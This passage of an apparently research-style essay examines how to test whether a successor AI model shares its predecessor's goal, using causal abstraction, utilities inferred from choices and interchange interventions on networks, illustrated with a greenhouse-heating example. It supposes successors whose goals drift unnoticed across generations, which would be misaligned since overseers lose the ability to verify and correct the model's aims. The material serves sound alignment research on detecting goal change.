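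If the successor only splits an old possibility, as when "one heater" becomes two, τ still works and the new distinctions lie within its fibres. But suppose the successor learns that a heater can burn the greenhouse down. The predecessor's model has no outcome that matches a fire. If τ must map the fire to something, the closest match is probably "hot", and the pullback then values a fire at 0.4, higher than a cold greenhouse. It would be safer to leave τ undefined for the fire and say that the comparison does not cover it.

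### Merging outcomes on causal grounds

Causal feature learning, developed by Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues, derives coarse variables from detailed data without regard to what anyone wants. It merges two values of a cause if each effect is equally likely under both, and two values of an effect if they are equally likely whatever the cause.

Kinney and Watson use an invented example about smoking and age at death to show what can go wrong. Each cell gives the probability that a person dies within an age range, followed by the person's utility for that outcome.

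| Habit | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 90 | After 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 (−950) | 0.25 (1,100) | 0.698 (2,100) | 0.026 (2,150) |
| Other brands | 0.024 (−990) | 0.25 (1,050) | 0.702 (2,050) | 0.024 (2,145) |
| No smoking | 0.001 (−1,000) | 0.05 (1,000) | 0.948 (2,000) | 0.001 (2,050) |

For each habit, death before 50 is exactly as likely as death after 90. Causal feature learning therefore merges the two into one outcome, although their utilities differ by more than 3,000 in every row. Requiring an exact transformation would not prevent this, because nothing else in the model depends on the age of death. We could merge any of the ages and the causal models would still match.

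This merger doesn't affect the smoker's own decision. The two ages of death are always equally likely, so we can give the merged outcome the average of their utilities, which is 600 for a Marlboro smoker. The expected utilities stay at about 1,772 for Marlboro, 1,729 for other brands and 1,947 for not smoking. The merged model becomes misleading when someone can influence the age of death in another way. A screening programme that turned early deaths into late ones would raise utility by about 3,000 for each person it saved, but in the merged model it would appear to do nothing.

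Kinney and Watson propose a pragmatic version of the method, which takes the agent's utility as an input. It merges two effects only if the agent values them equally whatever the cause, so early and late deaths stay separate. It merges two causes if both achieve the highest expected utility or if both fall short. Marlboro and the other brands both fall short, so the method merges them into "smoking". The original method would keep them separate because of differences as small as 0.026 versus 0.024.

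With this rule, the coarse model depends on the goal. Kinney and Watson reanalysed 13,140 weeks of data on Pacific winds and sea temperatures, in which the original method had found four wind patterns. When they gave the new method the utility of an agent that strongly prefers a temperature of 26°C, it found only one distinct pattern, an extreme form of the westerly wind that causes El Niño.

They anticipate the objection that such a method discovers nothing about the world and merely "regurgitates the interests of an arbitrary agent", and reply that scientific discovery always serves some goal. That is a reasonable answer for a scientist who knows what she wants to find out, but it doesn't help someone trying to learn whether two goals are the same. If we use the successor's utility to decide which outcomes τ may merge, that utility is constant on every fibre of τ by construction, so we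 can no longer detect a successor that cares about new distinctions.

The rule for merging causes is even less suitable. For the predecessor, neither turning the heating off nor turning it fully on is the best action, so the rule would merge the two, although one leaves the greenhouse cold and the other makes it hot. Every agent has a best action and some worse ones, so models reduced to that distinction look alike whatever the agents want. It seems better to choose τ on causal grounds and then use the utilities only to check whether τ has merged outcomes that the successor values differently.

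### Preferences that follow from causal discoveries

We can judge a new preference by its origin as well as its size. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, gives the example of a headache pill. How much we value taking it depends on whether we have a headache, because we believe it relieves headaches. If we learned that it had no effect, having a headache should no longer affect how much we value taking it.

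Vassend generalises this into a rule about utilities, modelled on the causal Markov condition, a standard rule about probabilities. Under that condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from the variables it affects. Vassend's rule replaces direct causes with direct effects. Once we fix a variable's direct effects, the value it adds may depend on its own causes but not on anything else. The value that X adds to Y is u(X, Y) − u(Y).

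For example, an antibiotic may relieve a patient's symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, and a risk factor makes the reaction more likely. If we suppose that the reaction will occur, or that it won't, the risk factor should not further affect the value of giving the antibiotic. The rule applies only if the model includes every shared effect of its variables. Someone who doesn't know that orange juice interacts badly with a medicine will see no reason to consider the two together.

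Vassend derives the rule from three assumptions. The first is that a variable's later effects don't change the value it adds once we fix its direct effects. The second is that an intervention doesn't change utilities in the parts of the model it leaves alone. The third is that we should judge an intervention by what it causes.

If a utility obeys the rule, it is a sum of terms, one for each variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct effects, so we know which parts of the utility to revise after a causal discovery. When we add a newly discovered shared effect to the model, we need a term for the effect and new terms for its direct causes, but we can keep all the other terms.

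Suppose the successor discovers that the second heater and the water pump both make noise. It then needs a term for noise, and it may revise its terms for the second heater and the pump. But the discovery gives it no reason to change how it values temperature or the first heater. If it did change those values, it would have changed its goal for some other reason.

We can also test whether the noise explains the successor's dislike of the second heater by soundproofing that heater. If the successor becomes indifferent between the two, the dislike was about noise. The tolerant view then looks reasonable if the predecessor would also have minded the noise had it known about it. If the successor still avoids the silent heater, it has acquired a preference that the discovery doesn't explain.

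The rule does not specify what the revised values should be, and it allows a basic dislike of the second heater. The utility u(T) − 0.1·H2 satisfies the rule because running the second heater subtracts 0.1 whatever the first heater is doing. A penalty that applied only when the second heater ran alone would violate the rule and suggest that the model had left out some joint effect of the heaters, such as uneven warmth. The rule is also advice for rational agents. On the standard view in decision theory, a utility records what an agent prefers, however complicated those preferences are, and training may well produce an AI model whose preferences violate the rule.

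### When neither model is coarser

Suppose the predecessor also tracked whether a lamp was on, and the successor left out the lamp when it split the heating into two heaters. Each model draws a distinction that the other lacks, so neither is an abstraction of the other, and the test as we stated it does not apply.

A deeper difficulty is that sameness is symmetric and transitive, whereas abstraction runs in only one direction. If A has the same goal as B, then B should have the same goal as A, and if B also has the same goal as C, then A should have the same goal as C. The problem is worse for the tolerant view, under which a successor that dislikes the second heater and one that dislikes the first could both count as having the predecessor's goal in a more refined form, even though they disagree with each other.

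One remedy is to require abstraction in both directions. *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (Otsuka and Saigo, 2022) distinguishes an abstraction, which goes one way, from an equivalence, which is reversible. Mutual abstraction is symmetric, and it is transitive because abstractions compose. But if both models have finitely many outcomes and each map must reach every outcome of the other model, the outcomes must correspond one to one, so two models pass only if one is a relabelling of the other. Even the original greenhouse example fails, because the successor has 12 outcomes and the predecessor has nine.

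We could instead look for a coarser model that both models share. In the lamp example, the shared model could contain the number of heaters running and the temperature. The goals are the same if we can express both utilities in the shared model and they agree there up to a positive affine transformation. This requires that the predecessor's utility not depend on the lamp and that the successor's not depend on which heater is running.

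This test is too easy to pass if it compares only the causal models, because a model with only one outcome is an abstraction of every model. Comparing utilities as well prevents the worst of this problem, because a single outcome has a single utility, so only agents that are indifferent to everything can pass using the one-outcome model.

Comparing utilities also helps with transitivity. Suppose model A represents only the temperature, B represents the temperature and the lamp, and C represents only the lamp. A and B share the temperature, and B and C share the lamp, but A and C share only the one-outcome model. But B's goal matches A's only if B's utility doesn't depend on the lamp, and it matches C's only if B's utility doesn't depend on the temperature. So B can match both only if its utility is the same for every outcome. In general, if B's utility matches those of two other models, we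 can merge outcomes further until all three utilities fit into one shared model. We would still have to check that this shared model is a causal abstraction of all three.

The last option is to pull both utilities back to a finer model that both models simplify, and compare them there. In this example, the finer model would contain both heaters, the temperature and the lamp. This can reveal agreement that we would miss if we compared only heater counts and temperatures. Suppose a single switch controls the lamp and the second heater, so that they are always on or off together. If the predecessor's utility is 0.1 lower when the lamp is on, and the successor's is 0.1 lower when the second heater is on, the two utilities are equal for every possible outcome.

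Any two causal models have a shared finer model, because we can put them side by side in one large model without connecting them. If we do this with a greenhouse and a game of chess, the temperature and the result of the game vary independently, so the two utilities can't match unless both are constant. But if we were free to design the finer model, we could connect the chessboard to the heating so that the greenhouse was warm exactly when White won. An agent that wanted warmth would then appear to share a goal with one that wanted White to win.

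We therefore have to choose the finer model and specify how each of the two models simplifies it before looking at the utilities. The finer model should be the best available description of the real system.

| Version of the test | Symmetric | Transitive | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way abstraction | no | yes | does not apply if neither model is coarser |
| Mutual abstraction | yes | yes | finite models pass only if they are relabellings |
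| Shared coarser model | yes | yes for utilities, but the causal match needs checking | the one-outcome model fits every causal model |
| Shared finer model, fixed in advance | yes | yes | requires a detailed model of the real system |

The shared finer model is the most demanding of these options, but it seems the best in principle because it reduces the question to whether two utility functions on the same outcomes differ only by a positive affine transformation.

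No version stays transitive if it tolerates small differences, because they can add up over generations. If each generation assigned the second heater a value 0.1 lower than the last did, the fifth successor would value full heating at −0.1 and would choose to leave the greenhouse cold.

### Models with some variables in common

*Equivalent Causal Models* (Beckers, 2020) proposes a symmetric and transitive way of comparing causal models that share some variables. Two models are equivalent if they agree on all the essential causal information about those variables. For instance, one model may contain only C and E, where E copies C. Another may add a variable D, where D copies C and E copies D. The models are equivalent for C and E because the number of steps between them is inessential. Models with exactly the same variables are equivalent only if they are identical.

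Beckers requires agreement about which changes can lead to which other changes, both in general and in each particular situation, and about which values are sufficient for which others. A value is directly sufficient for an effect if it guarantees that effect regardless of everything else in the model. It is sufficient if a chain of such guarantees links it to the effect.

A weaker standard, due to Joseph Halpern, requires only that the models give the same result for every intervention on the variables they share. Beckers thinks this misses something, and we can adapt his example to the greenhouse. Suppose the greenhouse has an electric heater and a gas heater, and whenever the gas heater is on, it cuts off the electricity to the electric one. One model includes this detail. The other has only the rule that the greenhouse is warm if the electric heater's switch is on or the gas heater is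 on. Both models give the same result for every setting of the switch and the gas heater. But the switch is sufficient for warmth only in the simple model, because in the detailed one, turning it on does nothing while the gas heater is running.

Halpern's weaker standard looks adequate for comparing choices, but Beckers's would matter if we wanted to know which heater had kept the plants alive.

Both standards assume that we already know which variables the models share, but two AI models don't come with matching labels for their variables. Beckers planned to extend his definitions to models connected by a state map in future work.

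### Different sensors and natural latents

Comparing two models is harder still when their inputs and outputs differ. De Blanc's corridor avoided this problem because the agent had the same movements and sensor readings before and after its discovery. But suppose the predecessor reads a thermometer and turns a dial, while the successor watches the greenhouse through an infrared camera and controls the electricity supply. The successor then has to infer the temperature, which the predecessor observes directly. John Wentworth has posed the general problem of taking a utility over a hidden variable in one model and finding the equivalent utility in another model whose inputs and outputs may differ. We would have to find one model's sensors and actions within the other, or find both models' sensors and actions within a single model of the world. The second approach again requires a shared finer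 model.

People seem to pass concepts to each other without first agreeing on a detailed model of the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a partial explanation, which also suggests where a shared coarser model might come from. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X1 and X2, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means it accounts for the whole connection between X1 and X2. Once we know the latent, learning one observable doesn't help us predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

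She can be sure if and only if her latent also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, which means that she can work it out from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. A latent that satisfies both conditions is called natural. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can work it out from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn practically nothing about one portion from the details of a distant one.

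The argument is short:

- If Alice's latent is natural, both observables carry the information in it. Anything they share has to pass through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines hers.
- Conversely, nothing stops Bob from using X1 itself as his latent, or X2. For Alice's guarantee to hold in both cases, each observable has to determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the translation works in both directions.

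The result tolerates some error. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. So someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority.

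When we compare goals, the function from Bob's latent to Alice's serves as a state map. If Alice's utility depends only on her natural latent, we can use this function to express her utility in Bob's concepts. We also don't have to choose the shared concept ourselves, because the agents' predictions determine it. In the greenhouse, a goal about temperature should carry over, since the air in any corner reveals the temperature. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a preference about which heater is running, because the air in a distant corner may not reveal that.

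Natural latents don't always exist, and Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2. The theorem also covers only predictions, not interventions. For the predecessor and the model that had the greenhouse backwards, the value that H and the temperature share is a natural latent, since either variable reveals it. The two models can translate it perfectly, but they still disagree about whether turning the dial will warm the greenhouse.

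## How can a model's goal be found before it is compared?

The test compares two causal models and two utilities. In the greenhouse example we wrote all four down, but nobody can do that for a trained AI model. The easiest evidence to get is the AI model's choices, and several results show how much of a causal model and a utility we can recover from them.

### Preferences over interventions

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) start with an agent that can compare any two actions. The simplest actions are interventions, such as do(H = 1). Others are conditional, such as "if the gardener left the dial at 0, set it to 1, and otherwise do nothing". They prove that if the agent's preferences obey five axioms, then there is a causal model, a probability distribution over the background conditions and a utility function such that the agent prefers one action to another exactly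 when the first has higher expected utility.

We can infer a model's causal model from which interventions it is indifferent between. Suppose the dial is at 0 and the greenhouse is cold. The predecessor is indifferent between our setting the dial to 1 and our setting the dial to 1 while also forcing the temperature to 1, because it expects a temperature of 1 anyway. But it would object if we forced the temperature to 2. So in its causal model, do(H = 1) leads to T' = 1. The AI model that had the greenhouse backwards would want us to force the temperature to 1, because it expects the greenhouse to stay cold when someone moves the dial.

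In plain words, the axioms are:

- **Cancellation.** Take two lists of actions that, between them, prescribe the same interventions equally often in every situation. The agent can't like every action on the first list at least as much as its partner on the second, and one of them more.
- **Model uniqueness.** The agent has no doubts about the equations, so each background condition leads to at most one outcome that matters to it.
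- **Definiteness.** Every intervention leads to some value of every other variable.
- **Centeredness.** Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- **Recursivity.** There are no causal loops.

The second axiom is less restrictive than it looks. If an agent is unsure whether the dial is connected, we can add "connected or not" to the background conditions.

Halpern and Piermont prove that the causal model is unique if only one value of each variable produces the indifference described above. That fails for variables the agent doesn't care about. Suppose the greenhouse has an indicator lamp and the predecessor has no interest in it. It then doesn't mind whether we set the lamp along with the dial, so its preferences can't show whether it expects the dial to affect the lamp. This is harmless for comparing goals as long as the lamp affects nothing that either model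 values. (They state that the condition is also necessary, but the printed proof only shows that it is sufficient. The predecessor itself violates the condition, because it doesn't care where the dial is once we fix the temperature. Its causal model is still unique, because it expects the dial to affect the temperature and the axioms rule out a loop.)

The utility is harder to identify because Halpern and Piermont allow it to depend on the background conditions, so a change in probability can offset a change in importance. For example, an agent that thinks all three overnight dial positions are equally likely makes the same choices as one that thinks position 0 is twice as likely as either of the others but cares half as much about what happens on nights when the dial is at 0.

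Even if we assume that the three kinds of night are equally likely and that utility depends only on temperature, we learn only that a hot greenhouse is worth between 1/3 and 1/2, on a scale where cold is 0 and mild is 1. The predecessor would rather have heat on all three kinds of night than a mild greenhouse on one and a cold one on the other two, so heat is worth more than 1/3. It would rather have a mild greenhouse on one kind of night and a cold one on another than heat on both, so heat is worth less than 1/2. Comparing other plans doesn't narrow the range. To get closer to 0.4, we would have to add something like a roulette wheel to the background conditions to offer gambles with finer probabilities.

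The method also needs many comparisons, including some between actions the agent could never take. The predecessor's model allows 16 interventions, or 4,096 plans if the intervention can depend on where the gardener left the dial. The theorem covers only single decisions, not sequences.

### Watching for the point where an agent switches

Another approach is to watch what an agent does in many altered environments. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove the theorem mentioned in the first section, that we can recover a causal model from such observations if we already know the agent's utility. They alter the environment with local interventions, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value, such as by fixing, shifting or flipping it. They also mix interventions at random, hide some of the agent's observations, and tell the agent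 what they have changed.

Suppose an AI model decides each morning whether to move seedlings into a greenhouse whose temperature it can't control. Moving them is worth 1 if the greenhouse is warm and −1 if it is cold. Keeping them indoors is worth 0. To find out how likely the model thinks sunshine is to warm the greenhouse, we tell the model that we will intervene, making the day sunny with probability α and otherwise making the greenhouse cold.

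If the model assigns probability p to sunshine working, moving the seedlings has an expected utility of 2αp − 1, which is positive when α is above 1/(2p). So if the model starts moving the seedlings when α reaches 0.625, its p is 0.8.

Richens and Everitt apply the same method repeatedly to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the utility. If the agent's regret (the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy) is small, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most proportional to it. They also prove a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can choose almost optimally after such interventions. The theorem holds for "almost all" problems because some variables don't affect the agent's choices. For instance, if the agent's utility depends only on the average temperature, its choices won't reveal a variable that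 changes how much the temperature fluctuates but not its average.

This helps with the first condition of our test. If a predecessor and its successor both choose almost optimally under the same wide range of interventions, their choices imply causal models that are close to the truth, and therefore close to each other wherever they overlap. But it doesn't help with the second condition, because it takes the utility as an input.

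A wrong utility would also give us the wrong causal model. If we had assumed that losing the seedlings lowers utility by 0.6 instead of 1, the same switch at 0.625 would have implied that p is 0.6. We could check the utility by making the greenhouse warm with probability β and cold otherwise. The model would then switch at β = 0.5 if the loss lowers utility by 1, and at β = 0.375 if it lowers utility by 0.6, whatever the model believes about sunshine. This works only if we know that the model's utility depends only on the temperature and the seedlings.

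The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which leaves a more serious gap. In such decisions, adding to the agent's utility any amount that depends only on the environment changes none of its choices. The seedling model might assign high or low utility to warm greenhouses, and we couldn't tell which until someone gave it control of the heating.

Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with an extension to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. It also notes that in earlier proofs, the agent is told which task or environment it is in, and this input is then varied. An agent that sees only its own history must keep any such information in memory, so the paper examines what that memory must contain.

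*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives the companion result for agents that pursue goals with several steps. According to Levine, the error in each recovered probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the agent can handle goals made of n sub-goals in sequence, even if it usually fails. Going from 25 sub-goals to 100 would halve the guaranteed limit on the error. The paper also suggests a variant in which the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, not the real world. That would be more useful for comparing goals, since an AI model's actions depend on its own model of the world.

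### When past behaviour fits two causal models

Observing an agent in only one environment is not enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It correctly predicts the effects of both on its current patients, and we know its goal is to maximise a health score that is 0 or 1 for each patient. It then starts to see patients who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the earlier patients had.

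Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit everything observed so far. Their predictions for the average score are as follows.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| With the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| With the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The models make different predictions for the 60% of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. In the first model, treatment 1 then works for two-thirds of them and treatment 0 for none. In the second, treatment 0 works for all of them and treatment 1 for none. Two AI models could therefore have the same goal and the same record and still choose different treatments once the drug is introduced.

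Bellot and colleagues prove that we can rule out a decision after an intervention like this exactly when its best case is worse than the worst case for some other decision. Here treatment 1 is sure to achieve only 0.4, while treatment 0 might achieve 0.8, so we can't rule out either. But suppose 90% of the earlier patients already had the new blood pressure, and that patients who had it and for whom treatment 1 worked made up 80% of all patients, against 40% for treatment 0. Then treatment 0 could reach at most 0.5 with the second drug, and we could be sure the AI would not choose it. Observations from one environment are most useful when the new environment resembles it.

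### Agents as mechanisms that respond

Jørgensen and colleagues build this kind of change into the definition of an agent. They pair every variable with a mechanism variable, whose value is the rule that sets the original variable. In the greenhouse, the mechanism of T' is the wiring, which determines the temperature that each dial position produces. The mechanism of H is the predecessor's policy for the dial.

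Mechanism variables have equations of their own. If someone rewires the heating and the predecessor knows about it, the predecessor changes its policy, so the policy depends on the wiring:

| Temperature at dial positions 0, 1 and 2 | Predecessor's choice |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | position 1 |
| 0, 2, 1 | position 2 |
| 0, 0, 2 | position 2 |
| 0, then 1 with probability q (otherwise 0), then 2 | position 1 if q is above 0.4, position 2 if it is below |

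Mechanisms can also depend on each other in a loop, as when two players each choose a strategy in response to the other's. Several combinations of strategies may then be stable.

Jørgensen and colleagues call a mechanism an agent with a given utility if its policy is rational for that utility in every possible setting of the other mechanisms. They mainly use best response as the standard of rationality, which allows only the policies with the highest expected utility in each setting.

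A constant utility fits any behaviour, so anything is an agent by this definition. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given what it observes, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes Levine's thermostat, which never changes its rule. But it doesn't exclude the constant utility, because the choices in the table would also be best responses for an agent that didn't care about temperature and happened to break ties this way.

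We can work out the predecessor's utility function u from the table if we assume that it maximises expected utility, that it cares only about temperature, and that its choices here aren't just tie-breaks. The second row shows that it prefers mild to hot, and the third that it prefers hot to cold. The switch in the last row shows that hot has utility 0.4 on a scale where cold is 0 and mild is 1. This determines u up to a positive affine transformation, which is all we need.

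A similar idea can distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The blog post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* describes an algorithm called Discovering Agents, which cuts the effects of a candidate goal variable on everything else and checks whether the agent still responds to changes in that variable. For example, we could switch to plants that thrive at any temperature. If the predecessor stopped adjusting the heating, it presumably wanted warmth only for the plants.

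The post objects that the algorithm needs variables like "temperature" or "decision" to start from, while an actual AI system gives us only a huge network of computations. It proposes requiring the model with convenient variables to be an exact transformation of that network.

### Goals at two levels of one system

Jørgensen and colleagues define a mechanised abstraction to relate a group of agents to a single larger agent. It resembles constructive abstraction, but ω translates interventions on mechanisms. If several combinations of strategies are stable after an intervention, the two models must give the same set of distributions over coarse outcomes. The abstraction is strong if every setting of the coarse mechanisms has a fine counterpart. Interventions can now include rewirings, so the agents' reactions to them must also match.

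The first application is the actor-critic system from the first section, where the actor follows the critic's scores and the critic tries to predict the reward. Suppose action 0 leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7. The chance of a reward is 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic then scores action 0 at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and action 1 at 0.66, so the actor picks action 1. If we swap the two states' reward probabilities, the scores become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor picks action 0.

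An agent that maximised the reward directly would make the same choices for all such probabilities, so the single-agent model is a valid abstraction of the actor-critic pair. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is a strong abstraction. The abstraction explains why the whole system behaves as if it had an incentive to influence the state, although an existing rule for reading incentives from a causal graph implies that neither the actor nor the critic has one. The single-agent model leaves out the critic, so it covers changes to the states and rewards but not tampering with the critic's scores.

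Some systems provably can't be agents at a higher level. If every fine mechanism that makes up a coarse mechanism is fixed, and the coarse model keeps every distinction in the information the coarse decision depends on, that decision can't be a non-trivial agent in any strong mechanised abstraction. For example, two heaters that follow fixed timers don't together form an agent that wants warmth.

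The coarse model must keep every distinction, because otherwise a system with a fixed rule can seem to adapt. Suppose a heater always switches on below 0°C, and the coarse model merges −5°C and 5°C into "cool". If the weather changes so that most cool nights are below freezing, the heater will run on more cool nights than before. In the coarse model, it would seem to have adapted to the weather, although its rule is the same.

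A shared utility doesn't guarantee a collective agent either. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would choose 1 twice. But two separate agents can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The single-agent model is not an abstraction of the pair under best response, but it becomes one if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. So if a single AI model replaced a team of AI agents and behaved differently, its goal might still be the same as theirs.

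The voting simulation from the first section tests how closely a coarse goal can fit in practice. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world's total. In the coarse model, the countries have utilities of the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate a change in the citizens' preferences into a change in the countries' utilities, and tested it on another 500. The errors below are mean absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the countries. The baseline predicts no change.

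| Voting rule | Error of the coarse model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each individual utility, so the coarse model is exact in this case. The error of 0.062 must come from the fitting, which makes it a useful benchmark for the median vote, where an exact match isn't guaranteed. The result for the random citizen is harder to interpret. The coarse model makes the same prediction for a given change in preferences whichever citizen is drawn, so much of its error may be due to chance.

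In these examples, the two levels describe the same decisions. The action, state and reward in the actor-critic system are the same variables at both levels, and translating between the levels doesn't change their values. A predecessor and its successor are separate systems that share no variables, so a good coarse description of one may not fit the other.

We could still adapt the definition, although Jørgensen and colleagues don't propose this. We would let the successor choose among different wirings of its heaters, let the predecessor choose among the translated wirings of its dial, and check that the successor's choices always translate to the predecessor's. If the wirings included gambles with every probability q, matching choices would imply that both models change their choice at q = 0.4.

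Even then, some preferences could go undetected. Suppose the successor dislikes running the second heater on its own. If the two heaters work equally well, it will use the first, which translates to do(H = 1), and appear to agree with the predecessor. The dislike would lead to worse results only if the first heater were less reliable than the second. But that wiring has no counterpart in the predecessor's model, because the effect of do(H = 1) would then depend on which heater ran.

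### Why choices don't determine a utility

If nobody ever rewires the greenhouse, we only see the model keep the dial at 1. That fits a utility of 0 for cold, 1 for mild and 0.4 for hot, but the utility of hot could also be 0.9 or −100, because any utility that is highest for mild gives the same policy. Seeing the model make more varied choices rules out more of these utilities, but three kinds of ambiguity remain.

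The first is harmless. For repeated decisions, different step-by-step rewards can represent the same goal even when they are not positive affine changes of each other. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the greenhouse starts cold. We add 9 to the agent's reward whenever the greenhouse goes from cold to warm, subtract 1 for each further night that it stays warm, and subtract 10 when it goes cold again. The discounted sum of these adjustments approaches zero over time, whatever the agent does. If it keeps the greenhouse warm forever, for example, it gains 9 and then loses 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. So we should compare the total values of whole histories, as in the earlier section on preferences, and not the rewards at each step.

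The second is a trade-off between what an agent wants and what it believes. Suppose a successor switches at q = 0.5 instead of 0.4 in the last row of the table of wirings. It may value a hot greenhouse at 0.5, or it may value it at 0.4, like its predecessor, but believe that the heating works only 80% as often as we told it. Levine notes that without further assumptions, we can't recover a goal and a causal model together from behaviour alone, even in principle, because the same behaviour fits many pairs of them. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observed it, which excludes many of these pairs. In this example, we could let the successor watch the heating until it learns the true probability, then check whether it still switches at 0.5.

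A third problem is that the model may have no goal. *General agents contain world models* points out that the classical theorems sometimes let us assign a world model and a utility to an agent that acts at random. Such an agent needs neither, so a utility that fits a model's past choices is worth comparing only if it also predicts new ones.

### What "the same goal" can then mean

It seems best to treat a model's goal as the set of all utility functions that fit its choices across a stated range of situations. We can then ask whether any utility function fits the choices of both a predecessor and its successor, and how far apart their utility functions could be, given what we have seen.

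Suppose the predecessor chooses the hot greenhouse over the gamble at q = 0.35 and takes the gamble at q = 0.45. Its utility for heat then lies between those numbers on the scale from cold to mild. Suppose the successor chooses heat at 0.38 and the gamble at 0.5. The two ranges overlap, so both models may have the same utility. But their utilities for heat could also differ by as much as 0.15, if the predecessor's is 0.35 and the successor's is 0.5. The successor's choices could then be up to 0.15 worse by the predecessor's standards, assuming that the causal models match and that both utilities depend only on temperature.

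The second question is more useful for safety, because the models pass the first more easily when evidence is poor. For example, if we hadn't tested either model's attitude to heat, the ranges would overlap completely. With the second question, poor evidence leaves a wide gap, and we can see which further choices would narrow it.

But an agent's choices can't reveal its attitude to something it has never been able to influence, such as the temperature in the seedling example. If we can't practically give the agent control over the temperature during testing, we would need other evidence, such as the model's activations.

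## How could the comparison be run on trained neural networks?

A neural network computes its output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. A trained network is a very large causal model, because each activation has an equation that sets it from earlier ones, the input serves as the background conditions, and anyone with access to the network can set any activation to any value. So we can treat the network as the fine model. But we don't know which of its activations, if any, stand for something like a goal.

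Interpretability researchers test guesses about this in four steps:

1. Write down a small causal model of the network's behaviour that includes the variable in question.
2. Choose an alignment map, which says which part of the activations stands for that variable.
3. Run the network on one input, the base, but set that part of the activations to the values it takes on another input, the source. This is an interchange intervention.
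4. Make the same swap in the small causal model, and check whether it gives the same output as the network.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the two outputs match. It therefore measures interventional consistency on average across interventions rather than in the worst case.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates the procedure with addition. Suppose we think a language model carries the one when it adds two numbers. The base is 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. If we give the small causal model the source's carry, it answers 32 instead of 42. If the language model also answers 32 after the corresponding swap, that is some evidence that we have found its carry digit.

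*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) explains that when an activation value is taken from another input, that input and the small causal model determine what the value means. If we set the activations to arbitrary numbers instead, we wouldn't know what those numbers represented in the network.

### One interchange with a goal variable

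Suppose the successor in the greenhouse is a neural network. It reads a target temperature G (0, 1 or 2) from the gardener's instructions and the outdoor warmth W (0 or 1) from a sensor. It then switches on G − W heaters, or none if that number is negative. We want to know whether some part of its activations represents G.

| | Target G | Outdoor warmth W | Heaters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 |
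| Source | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the source's target | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The network switches on one heater whether it is given the base input or the source input. If it switches on two after the interchange, it can't have copied its answer from either input, so it must have combined the source's target with the base's weather.

Some pairs of inputs are less informative. If the three targets are equally likely and we choose pairs at random, both inputs have the same target in a third of the pairs, and the causal model predicts that the swap will change nothing. We would score at least 33% even if the activations we swapped had no effect on the heaters. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling of inputs can leave out crucial cases, and they choose pairs for which swapping different variables should lead to different outputs.

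### Distributed alignment search

Networks often spread one variable over many activations and mix several variables in each. Suppose the successor stores the target G and the weather W in two activations, 0.8G + 0.6W and −0.6G + 0.8W.

| | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Base (G = 1, W = 0) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Source (G = 2, W = 1) | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Wanted (G = 2, W = 0) | 1.6 | −1.2 |

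Copying only the first activation from the source gives (2.2, −0.6), which the rest of the network treats as a target of 2.12 and a warmth of 0.84. The difference is 1.28 heaters, so the network presumably still switches on one. Copying only the second activation gives 0.72 heaters, which also rounds to one. We would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the target.

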